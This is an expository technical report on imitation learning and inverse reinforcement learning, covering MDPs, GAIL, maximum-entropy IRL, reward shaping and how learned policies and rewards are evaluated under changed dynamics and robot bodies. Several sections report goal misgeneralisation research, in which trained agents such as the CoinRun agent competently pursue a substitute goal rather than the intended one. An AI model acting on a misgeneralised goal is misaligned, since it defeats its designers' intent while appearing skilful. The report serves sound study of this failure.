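# Policy generalisation and reward recovery: how learning from demonstrations is evaluated under new conditions

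## Background: learning policies and rewards from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations means training an artificial agent, such as a robot or a route planner, on records of someone doing the task. It suits tasks that people perform easily but find hard to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

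A system can learn either a policy or a reward function from such records. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function scores states, actions or transitions, and so describes what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The choice makes little difference to the agent's behaviour while the task stays the same. It matters when the task changes, for example when a wall moves or a robot loses the use of a leg, and researchers have argued since the late 1990s that the reward is then more useful.

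### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that may respond at random. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. An MDP has six parts:

- S, the set of states the agent can be in;
- A, the set of actions it can take;
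- P(s' | s, a), the dynamics: the probabilities of the next state s' given the current state s and action a;
- ρ₀(s), the start distribution: the probability that an episode begins in state s;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step of delay;
- r(s, a, s'), the reward function. Many papers use the simpler forms r(s, a) or r(s).

A "new environment" is one in which one or more of these parts change. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) classifies research on generalisation by which part varies. The most important part for this report is P.

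Write π(a | s) for the probability that policy π assigns to action a in state s. Running the policy produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on, with probability

ρ₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The π factors belong to the agent and the others to the world, so an unchanged policy can produce quite different behaviour when P changes. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards:

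G = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning is the search for such a policy by trial and error, given the reward. Three more quantities describe how good a situation or a choice is:

- The value V^π(s) = E_π[G | s₀ = s] is the return to expect from state s when following π.
- The Q-function Q^π(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')] is the return to expect from taking action a once and following π afterwards.
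- The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is how much better or worse action a is than what π does on average in that state.

V\* and Q\* are the value functions of an optimal policy and satisfy V\*(s) = maxₐ Q\*(s, a). In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q\* value.

For example, suppose a robot is in a corridor with an exit at the right-hand end. Entering the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.9. The optimal value is 1 in the cell beside the exit, 0.9 one cell further back and 0.81 in the cell behind that. In the cell whose value is 0.9, moving right has a Q\* of 0.9. Moving left has a Q\* of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, because the robot must then walk back, so its advantage is −0.171. Q\* depends on the dynamics because it averages over next states. The best action therefore depends on both the reward and the dynamics,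 and the whole case for learning rewards rests on this.

### Imitation learning

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use demonstrations. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, usually by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. Training needs no reward and no access to the environment. The method's weakness is compounding error. A small mistake takes the agent into a state that the expert never visited, and because the demonstrations do not cover that state, the next mistake is likely to be larger. Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data.

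Their own method, GAIL, works on whole patterns of behaviour. Every policy has an occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state–action pair:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Two policies with the same occupancy measure are the same policy wherever they go, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert. GAIL pursues the match with a second neural network, the discriminator D, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pair. Training repeats three steps. The current policy runs in the environment and generates trajectories. A gradient step then pushes D up on the learner's pairs and down on the expert's. Finally a reinforcement learning step changes the policy so as to lower log D, which moves it towards pairs that look like the expert's. In one formula, the policy minimises and the discriminator maximises

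E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and λ sets how much that randomness counts.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two older methods on nine simulated control tasks, using trajectories of about 50 state–action pairs. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL equalled the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never passed 60 per cent of the expert's score. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm-reaching task, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts. The experiments measured imitation only in the expert's own environment, so they do not show how the copied policies would perform in another.

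GAIL's discriminator scores the difference between the expert and the current learner. The policy trains on this score somewhat as it would on a reward, but once the learner matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as a method for inferring rewards. Adversarial IRL, a later related method, restructures the discriminator so that a reward can be recovered from it.

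### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning finds behaviour from a given reward. IRL is needed because many tasks have no obvious reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess, which comes with a reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), with scrambling an egg, which has no such score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form: given optimal behaviour in an MDP, find the reward function that it optimises. They also identified the central difficulty, that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal.

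That difficulty mattered less for early methods, which were designed to reproduce the expert's behaviour more than to recover the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm outputs a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. The guarantee concerns performance in the original task.

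The version of IRL behind most current methods comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator prefers better paths but does not always take the best one. With deterministic dynamics, the probability of a path ζ is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(reward_θ(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the reward and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. Among all the distributions that match the expert's average behaviour on chosen features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preferences that the data do not call for.

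Ziebart and colleagues applied the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The reward used 22 features of the road. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always picked the fastest route.

When the world itself is random, the path formula goes wrong, because it gives a lucky outcome the same credit as a good choice. Maximum causal entropy IRL repairs this by placing the randomness only in the agent's actions. In the formulation of Gleave and Toyer, three equations define the modelled expert:

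Q_soft(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s')]

V_soft(s) = log Σₐ exp Q_soft(s, a)

π_θ(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

These are the ordinary value equations with the hard maximum over actions replaced by a smooth one. The exponent in the last line is a soft advantage, so the modelled expert takes an action more often the better it is, and bad actions keep a small probability. Learning consists of choosing θ to make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The log-likelihood is the expected value, over the demonstrations, of Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ). Substituting the last equation makes most terms cancel, provided the data follow the true dynamics, and leaves

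L(θ) = E_expert[Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E[V_soft(s₀)]

up to a constant. The first term rises when the reward scores the expert's actions highly. The second falls when the reward scores everything highly, which blocks the trivial solution of praising all behaviour. For a reward that is linear in its features, the gradient is the expert's expected feature counts minus the learner's, and learning stops when the two agree.

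In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward can have many optimal policies. An all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. With the entropy term, each reward has exactly one best policy, the soft-optimal policy. The all-zero reward now predicts random behaviour, which fits purposeful demonstrations badly. With enough demonstrations, the data therefore determine what the expert does in the states the expert visits, but they don't determine the reward, because many rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy.

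In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) construct a reward function directly from a policy. Take any policy p that gives every action some probability, and define the reward r(s, a) = log p(a | s). Suppose V_soft is zero everywhere. Then Q_soft equals log p, and V_soft is the log of the sum of p over actions, which is log 1, or zero, consistent with the assumption. The soft-optimal policy for this reward is therefore p itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to running IRL over rewards of this form. An IRL algorithm can therefore output a reward function that contains nothing beyond a cloned policy.

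### The argument for carrying the reward

Ho and Ermon asked why researchers should infer a reward at all, since IRL takes a lot of computation and is often judged by the actions it leads to anyway. The classic answer is that the reward is valuable in itself. *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the field in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell, who held that a reward defines a task in a more "succinct, robust, and transferable" way than a policy does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports a similar argument that Stuart Russell made in 1998: even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies.

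Suppose a technician wires the corridor robot's motors backwards, so that the command "right" moves it left. The old policy, which commands "right" in every cell, now never reaches the exit. The reward of 1 for entering the exit is still correct, and a robot that retrains on it will learn to command "left".

Economists reason in the same way about people. Rawat and Rust describe Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Because the country has little history of other tax rates, records of past purchases alone are not enough to predict how buyers would react to a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish buyers want from a car, then computed what the same buyers would choose under different taxes.

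The claims that a reward is compact and that it is robust to change are separate, and one can hold without the other. The taxi model is compact, with 22 features for a network of 300,000 road segments. But the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route preferences for Google Maps, has 360 million parameters, so a learned reward is not always small. Robustness matters more, but Russell's reasoning about it concerns the true reward, while training produces a learned one. In the corridor example, IRL might have returned the log-policy reward, built from a policy that commands "right" 95 per cent of the time. That reward assigns about −0.05 to "right" and −3.0 to "left" and does not depend on where the exit is. Maximum-entropy retraining on it with the motors reversed would yield the old policy again, and the robot would move away from the exit.

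Recent papers hedge the claim that rewards generalise better than policies. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can transfer to unseen dynamics "in principle", and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability* (2025) qualifies the benefits with "ideally". The claim is best treated as a hypothesis about particular methods and changes in conditions, to be settled by proof or experiment.

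### Two routes into a new environment

Let P be the dynamics during the demonstrations and P' the dynamics afterwards. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned reward and π̂ the learned policy. J(π; P', r) is the expected return of policy π under dynamics P' and reward r.

An agent can simply run the old policy. Its score is J(π̂; P', r), and no further learning takes place. Or it can retrain: find the policy π' that maximises J(π; P', r̂), then score that policy by J(π'; P', r). The learned reward guides the training, but the true reward does the marking. Villin and colleagues measure the success of retraining by what it loses,

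max over π of J(π; P', r) − J(π'; P', r)

with an entropy term added to each return. Without that term the quantity is the regret: the true return lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward instead of the truly best one.

Running the old policy requires only the new environment, and a low score counts directly against the policy. Retraining with the learned reward requires a full course of reinforcement learning, either in a simulator or in a real environment where the agent's mistakes are tolerable. A low score after retraining may mean that the learned reward was wrong, or only that training didn't find the policy that maximises it.

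## What it means for a policy to generalise

A policy generalises to the extent that it earns a high true return in new conditions when an agent runs it there without further training. That return, J(π̂; P', r), is hard to interpret alone, since a robot on three legs may walk more slowly than one on four however good its policy is. Researchers therefore compare the policy with an oracle, a policy trained on the true reward in the test environment itself:

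gap to the oracle = J(π_oracle; P', r) − J(π̂; P', r)

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the same formula with the best possible policy in the oracle's place, and call the result expected regret. No learned reward enters into it, so it differs from regret as defined earlier. Some studies rescale the score so that a simple baseline policy gets 0 and the oracle gets 1:

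[J(π̂; P', r) − J(π_base; P', r)] / [J(π_oracle; P', r) − J(π_base; P', r)]

The rescaled score depends on the choice of baseline, and a weaker baseline makes the same policy look better.

The corridor robot's policy is to command "right" in every cell. If the robot starts one cell further from the exit than before, it still does as well as the oracle, so the gap is zero. If its motors are reversed and it starts in the cell whose value was 0.9, it earns nothing while the oracle earns 0.9. Saying that a policy generalises therefore means little without specifying the change in conditions.

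### What changes, and what the agent receives

Four kinds of change matter most for a learned policy:

- Start states: the robot begins somewhere else, or in a layout it has not met.
- Goals: a different object or place now earns the reward. A policy takes no reward as input, so it can respond only if the new goal is visible in the state.
- Dynamics: the same action has different effects, because of friction, a load or a weaker motor.
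- Body: the robot has longer legs, a locked knee or a missing limb. This alters the dynamics, and it may also alter the sets of states and actions, since a robot with extra joints has more angles to read and more motors to command.

The categories overlap. A coin's position is part of the state, so moving the coin is formally a change of start state, but it could also naturally be called a change of goal because the agent must now go somewhere else.

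Studies also differ in what they let the agent do in the new environment. It may run the policy with only the current state as input. It may receive one demonstration of the new task and infer from it what to do. It may adapt from recent experience, using a policy of the form π(aₜ | s₀, a₀, …, sₜ), in which the network's weights stay fixed but each action depends on how the body responded to earlier ones. Or it may fine-tune the policy by resuming training. *H-Zero* (2025), for example, pretrains a policy on several humanoid robots and then briefly fine-tunes it on a new one.

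Fine-tuning does not count as policy generalisation because it adds training. The other arrangements do count, but they differ in difficulty because they give the policy different information, about the goal in the case of a demonstration and about the agent's body in the case of a few seconds of experience.

### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new environment because its skills no longer work there, or because it uses them for something nobody intended. The second kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. The main example is CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The agent trained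 by reinforcement learning for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, enough variety to make it skilful, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers tested it with the coin in a random reachable place, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

"Reach the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour in the training levels. A badly specified reward cannot explain the result, because the agent was trained on the true reward throughout.

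Return alone can hide this failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. A comparison with the oracle would have shown only that something was wrong, whereas the comparison with the script, which ignores the coin, shows that the agent's apparent partial success could be mostly explained by moving right.

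Langosco and colleagues also defined goal misgeneralisation formally, by comparing two explanations of a trajectory. The first is that an agent is seeking some reward from a list of candidates, and the second is that a fixed rule maps observations to actions without a goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its true return is low and the goal-seeking explanation fits better on average. The researchers tested this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculated probability that a goal-seeking agent had produced the paths was 0.9999 for those leading efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 for those that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the evidence in CoinRun is behavioural.

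An agent's behaviour doesn't always show which wrong goal it has learned. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end might be seeking the end wall or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases. Yet its value network, which estimates future return during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The policy and the value network had learned different substitutes for the coin, moving right and reaching the wall respectively.

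In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training mazes were consistent with both goals. The researchers compare the problem to the ambiguity of rewards in IRL.

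### How much variety the goal needs

A little variety of the right kind in training can remove the ambiguity. In experiments by Langosco and colleagues, goal generalisation improved greatly once 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper, describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level and could then handle coins placed anywhere.

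Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why training may produce a policy that pursues a substitute for the intended goal, even if some training levels distinguish the two. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in only a fraction α of training levels. A policy that perfectly pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each of these levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops at some policy whose average return is within a small ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, it could stop at this one. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

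In two of the three grid-world tasks, agents trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn levels pursued the substitute goal until the two goals called for different behaviour in about 10 per cent of levels. In the third task, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

One remedy is to keep training on the levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. If this optimisation succeeds to within ε, the policy's return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of levels in the training space. In tests, the strongest version worked in every task even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it used an exact calculation of the best return in each level. When the same method used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex task. The remedy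 also requires a correct reward signal in the unusual levels, which a system with only demonstrations lacks.

Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, used a different method. Their proprietary algorithm processed 50 test levels without receiving any reward there and produced two candidate rewards, roughly "get the coin" and "go right". A person picked one. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. Because the agent retrained in the test environment, the result shows that a reward can be carried over to new conditions but is not evidence that the original policy generalised.

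An agent with a misplaced goal can still have quite consistent preferences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then offered each agent all 276 pairings of 24 objects, including colours and shapes absent from training. For each agent they fitted one score per object, so that a larger difference in score meant a more reliable choice. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of pairings held out from the fitting. Agents trained on two objects kept seeking features of the first, even when the later training no longer rewarded those features. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so neither preference seems to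 be a fixed property of these networks.

All these agents learned from rewards. An imitator gets even less information, because the demonstrations show it what to do but include no rewards.

### MAGICAL: imitation from a single setting

Until about 2020, researchers mostly tested imitation learning in the environment where they had recorded the demonstrations. Some used improvised variants, such as a simulated ant with two of its four legs disabled. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, set out to vary the conditions one at a time. Their benchmark has eight tasks in a flat, simulated world, where a robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around. It might have to line the blocks up, or sort them by colour. All demonstrations of a task come from one fixed arrangement. The tests then apply up to seven changes:

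- Jitter shifts the robot and objects by up to 5 per cent of the possible range.
- Layout places them completely at random.
- Colour and Shape reassign the colours or shapes of the blocks.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their colours, shapes and positions.
- Dynamics slightly alters friction and motor strength.
- All combines every change that applies to the task.

A score of 1 means perfect performance, and 0 is what a robot gets by doing nothing. Each method learned from ten demonstrations per task, with five training runs. The average scores over all tasks included these:

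| Method | Original setting | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The averages hide large differences between easy and hard tasks. On all but the two simplest tasks, scores were close to zero whenever the layout or the number of blocks changed. In one task, the robot had to push out the single block that did not match its surroundings, but the robot drove forward in much the same arc wherever it started. When a block changed colour, robots sometimes froze or moved the wrong way.

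Standard remedies helped a little. Removing the randomly shifted, rotated and recoloured copies of images from the default training set cut GAIL's Jitter score from 0.69 to 0.32. A camera that followed the robot worked better than one fixed on the workspace, and switching to the fixed camera cut GAIL's Layout score from 0.22 to 0.03. Training on several tasks at once had mixed effects and often made transfer worse.

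Most of these failures differ from CoinRun's. The CoinRun agent was trained on 100,000 levels and kept its skills when the coin moved, but the MAGICAL robots were trained on only one arrangement and often lost the skill itself. Toyer and colleagues suggested that progress might need new ideas in multi-task learning or in how networks represent states and actions. In robot locomotion, much of the later progress came from training on far more varied conditions.

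### Policies trained over many bodies

Changing a robot's body severely tests Russell's claim that learned policies are unlikely to keep working after even slight changes. Early attempts to use one controller across different bodies were limited. *PolyMorph* (2026) recounts that MetaMorph controlled modular robots only in simulation, while GenLoco worked on real robots but concentrated on four-legged ones.

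The study *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) measured how the number of training bodies affects performance on new ones. The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying the sizes of their limbs, the number of knees and the range of their joints. They held out about a fifth for testing. For each training robot they produced an expert by reinforcement learning, then used behavioural cloning to fit one policy to two billion recorded steps from all the experts. The policy receives a description of each joint as well as its current reading. It combines these into a summary of fixed length and then computes one command per joint, which lets the same network run robots with different numbers of motors. Its test score is the average true return over the held-out bodies:

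J_test(π) = E over test bodies e of E_π[Σₜ R_e(sₜ, vₜ, aₜ)]

where vₜ is the velocity that the operator has commanded.

The score on held-out robots rose from 18 to nearly 30 as the share of training robots used increased from 5 to 100 per cent. Adding more recordings from the same 5 per cent of robots soon stopped helping. Four- and six-legged robots gained little beyond about 100 training robots, while humanoids kept improving. The final policy, trained on 817 robots, also walked on two real robots absent from its training, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1, though less well on the H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's rear knees, the robot walked with a stable limp.

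This is behavioural cloning, the method that did poorly on MAGICAL. One reason for the difference is the variety of the demonstrations. Another is that the walking policy receives its goal, the commanded velocity, as an input, so it doesn't have to infer what the demonstrator wanted. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, used an even wider range of robots, with 50 designs and up to 10 million variations in a training run, and their policy also ran on real robots outside the training set.

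These policies need an accurate description of the robot's body, which may not be available if the robot is damaged. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a policy without this description, using reinforcement learning on about 100,000 generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The policy has a memory of its recent movements that can reach back about 18 seconds and carry over from a fall to the next attempt. The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots absent from training, in 1,000 environments each, and scored how far each robot got towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96 straight away and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for experts trained on each robot. On Boston Dynamics' Spot, it scored 1.00 against the expert's 0.99, which is possible because the expert is also a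 trained policy and may not perform as well as possible. A version that knew the robot's dimensions but had only a short memory averaged 0.78.

Liu and colleagues then damaged real robots. With one knee locked, a four-legged robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back and was walking on the other three legs within two or three seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then began to move by swinging its thighs widely. Neither condition had occurred in training. These individual demonstrations show that such recovery is possible, but not how often it happens.

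*Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to estimate the robot's joint limits and trunk mass from its last 20 steps, and gives the estimate to a frozen walking policy. In simulation, the estimate adjusted to a sudden change within 0.4 seconds. A real Go2 robot kept walking with a leg fully locked, or with a 5-kilogram load on its 15.7-kilogram body, where policies without adaptation failed. The load was within the range used in training, from 3 kilograms lighter to 7 kilograms heavier, so the experiment tests whether the robot can recognise a familiar kind of change more than whether it can handle a new one.

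Amputation takes a policy further from its training conditions. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), researchers recorded expert policies for a simulated robot when it was intact and after it had lost one, two or four limbs. They trained a single policy to predict the experts' actions from recent sensor readings, then cut up a physical robot in three ways not included in that training, one of which left a single module. In all three cases, the policy moved the robot further forward than the robot's original controller did. It did about as well as that controller when the robot was intact.

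Other results are weaker. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) describes a policy that helps small humanoids stand up after a fall, tested by leaving each of seven robots out of training in turn. It succeeded 72 per cent of the time on one unseen robot but only 17 to 42 per cent on the other six. The kind of variety in training matters as well as the amount. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a single policy ran on seven real humanoids without further training. A comparison policy, trained on cruder random variations that approximated the robot's rigid body as a box, worked only on robots of similar build.

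### What a surviving policy shows

Some policies can now work when the body they control changes, though many trained on one body still cannot. The successful ones have learned control rules that hold across a range of bodies, and some can also identify the body they are running on. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this identification inside their network. Its internal activity was similar for four humanoids during the first second but had separated into distinct clusters by the fifth.

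None of this is evidence that a system has recovered a reward. LocoFormer was trained on a hand-written reward, with terms for following the commanded speed and penalties for such things as excessive torque. The policy cloned from 817 experts learned from their actions without inferring the reward behind them. More generally, the score J(π̂; P', r) does not contain the learned reward r̂, so two systems with the same policy get the same score on every robot, even if one has inferred the true reward and the other has inferred that all behaviour is equally good.

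The walking tests also barely examine which goal a policy has learned. Every robot has the same task, and an operator supplies the desired velocity, so the experiments measure whether competence carries over. They could not detect a confusion like the one between the coin and the right-hand wall, because they never separate the intended goal from a plausible substitute.

These policies needed either the true reward or expert demonstrations on many bodies before they were tried on a new one, and a comparison with reward learning has to account for this. Training LocoFormer took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot, although that is little per robot when spread over 100,000 robots. A system that has only demonstrations from one demonstrator in one body lacks this preparation, so learning a reward and retraining may still be the better option for it if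 the learned reward is good enough to train on.

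## What it means to recover a reward

A learned reward is worth carrying into a new environment only if an agent that trains on it there ends up doing what the true reward calls for. The two rewards don't have to be the same for that. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles the return of every policy but leaves the best policy where it was. Researchers therefore work with several standards of recovery. From the strictest to the loosest, a learned reward r̂ may be:

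- identical to the true reward r;
- equal to r up to a constant, so that r̂ = r + c;
- equal to r up to positive scaling and potential shaping, so that r̂(s, a, s') = k · r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), where k is a positive number and the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number;
- a reward with the same optimal policies as r under all dynamics;
- a reward with the same optimal policies as r in the training environment only.

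A reward that meets one of these standards also meets all the looser ones. For example, adding a constant c to the reward is the same as shaping it with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

That equivalence holds only if the task never ends, or if the constant continues after it ends. The corridor robot earns 1 for entering the exit, which ends the episode. If a learned reward adds 1 to every step, leaving from the cell beside the exit earns 2, while wandering forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the robot would avoid the exit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires the potential to be zero in states where the task ends.

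If a recovered reward meets any standard except the last, retraining on it in a new environment causes no loss of performance, provided that training finds the best policy. Meeting only the last standard does not rule out a loss, and without further assumptions, demonstrations from a single environment can guarantee only that standard.

### Why potential shaping is harmless

Reward shaping began as a way to speed up reinforcement learning by adding small rewards as hints, but a careless hint can change the task. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it collected the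 reward on part of every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell, in the 1999 paper that the slides present, also called *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a bonus can't have this effect if it equals the discounted change in a potential, γΦ(s') − Φ(s). A potential works like height on a hill: the cyclist gains something on the way up and pays it back on the way down. The shortest version of the proof, which Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give, adds up the bonuses along a trajectory of T steps:

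[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as the trajectory grows longer. The shaped return then becomes G − Φ(s₀), where G is the original return. Policies do not affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

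The original proof reaches the same conclusion through the Q-function. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for Q\* shows that the shaped problem's optimal Q-function is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). This shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Klassen notes that the identity holds for the Q-function of any policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies.

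The cancellation does not involve the dynamics P, so it holds whatever the actions do. This is why a shaped version of the true reward counts as a successful recovery even if its values are very different from the original's.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without assumptions about the MDP, any other added term can change which policy is best. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds if some transitions are known to be impossible, as long as the agent's choice of action can decide between any two states that might come next.

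The converse concerns terms that are safe to add to every reward. Two particular rewards can agree under all dynamics for another reason, as an example in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows. Suppose action a₁ in state s₁ earns 1 if the agent stays in s₁ and 0.5 if it moves to s₂, and nothing else earns reward. A second reward swaps the two values. Under any dynamics limited to these outcomes, the best policy for either reward is to take a₁ in s₁ as often as possible, because no other action earns reward. But no combination of scaling and shaping turns one reward into the other, so agreement under all dynamics is a slightly looser standard than equality up to scaling and shaping.

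### A learned reward that repeats the old policy

A small example shows the difference between a reward that works everywhere and one that works only in training. An agent starts in state s₀ and chooses between action L, which leads to state A, and action R, which leads to state B. It then stays in that state forever. The true reward is 1 for every step in A and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

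Being in A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and being in B is worth 0. From s₀, action L is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and action R is worth 0. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action, so L has an advantage of 0 and R has an advantage of −9. The advantage is 0 in A and B, where there is nothing to choose.

The advantage is a perfectly good reward in this environment. An agent that trains on it compares 0 for L with −9 for R, picks L and ends up in A. Now suppose the effects of the actions are swapped, so that L leads to B and R leads to A. Three agents face the new situation:

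| What the agent carries over | Its choice in s₀ | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The copied policy | L | 0 |
| The advantage, used as a reward for retraining | L | 0 |
| The state-only reward, 1 in A and 0 elsewhere | R | 9 |

The second agent completes reinforcement learning in the new environment and ends up with the old policy. Its regret is 9, the largest possible here.

Such a reward is a realistic outcome of training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced adversarial IRL, or AIRL. In its simplest form, the discriminator is

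D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

where f is the quantity that AIRL learns and π is the current policy. As in GAIL, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere once the learner matches the expert. Then exp f(s, a) equals π(a | s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's policy, or its soft advantage. Fu and colleagues call this an entangled reward, because it judges each action by what the best policy would do under the training dynamics.

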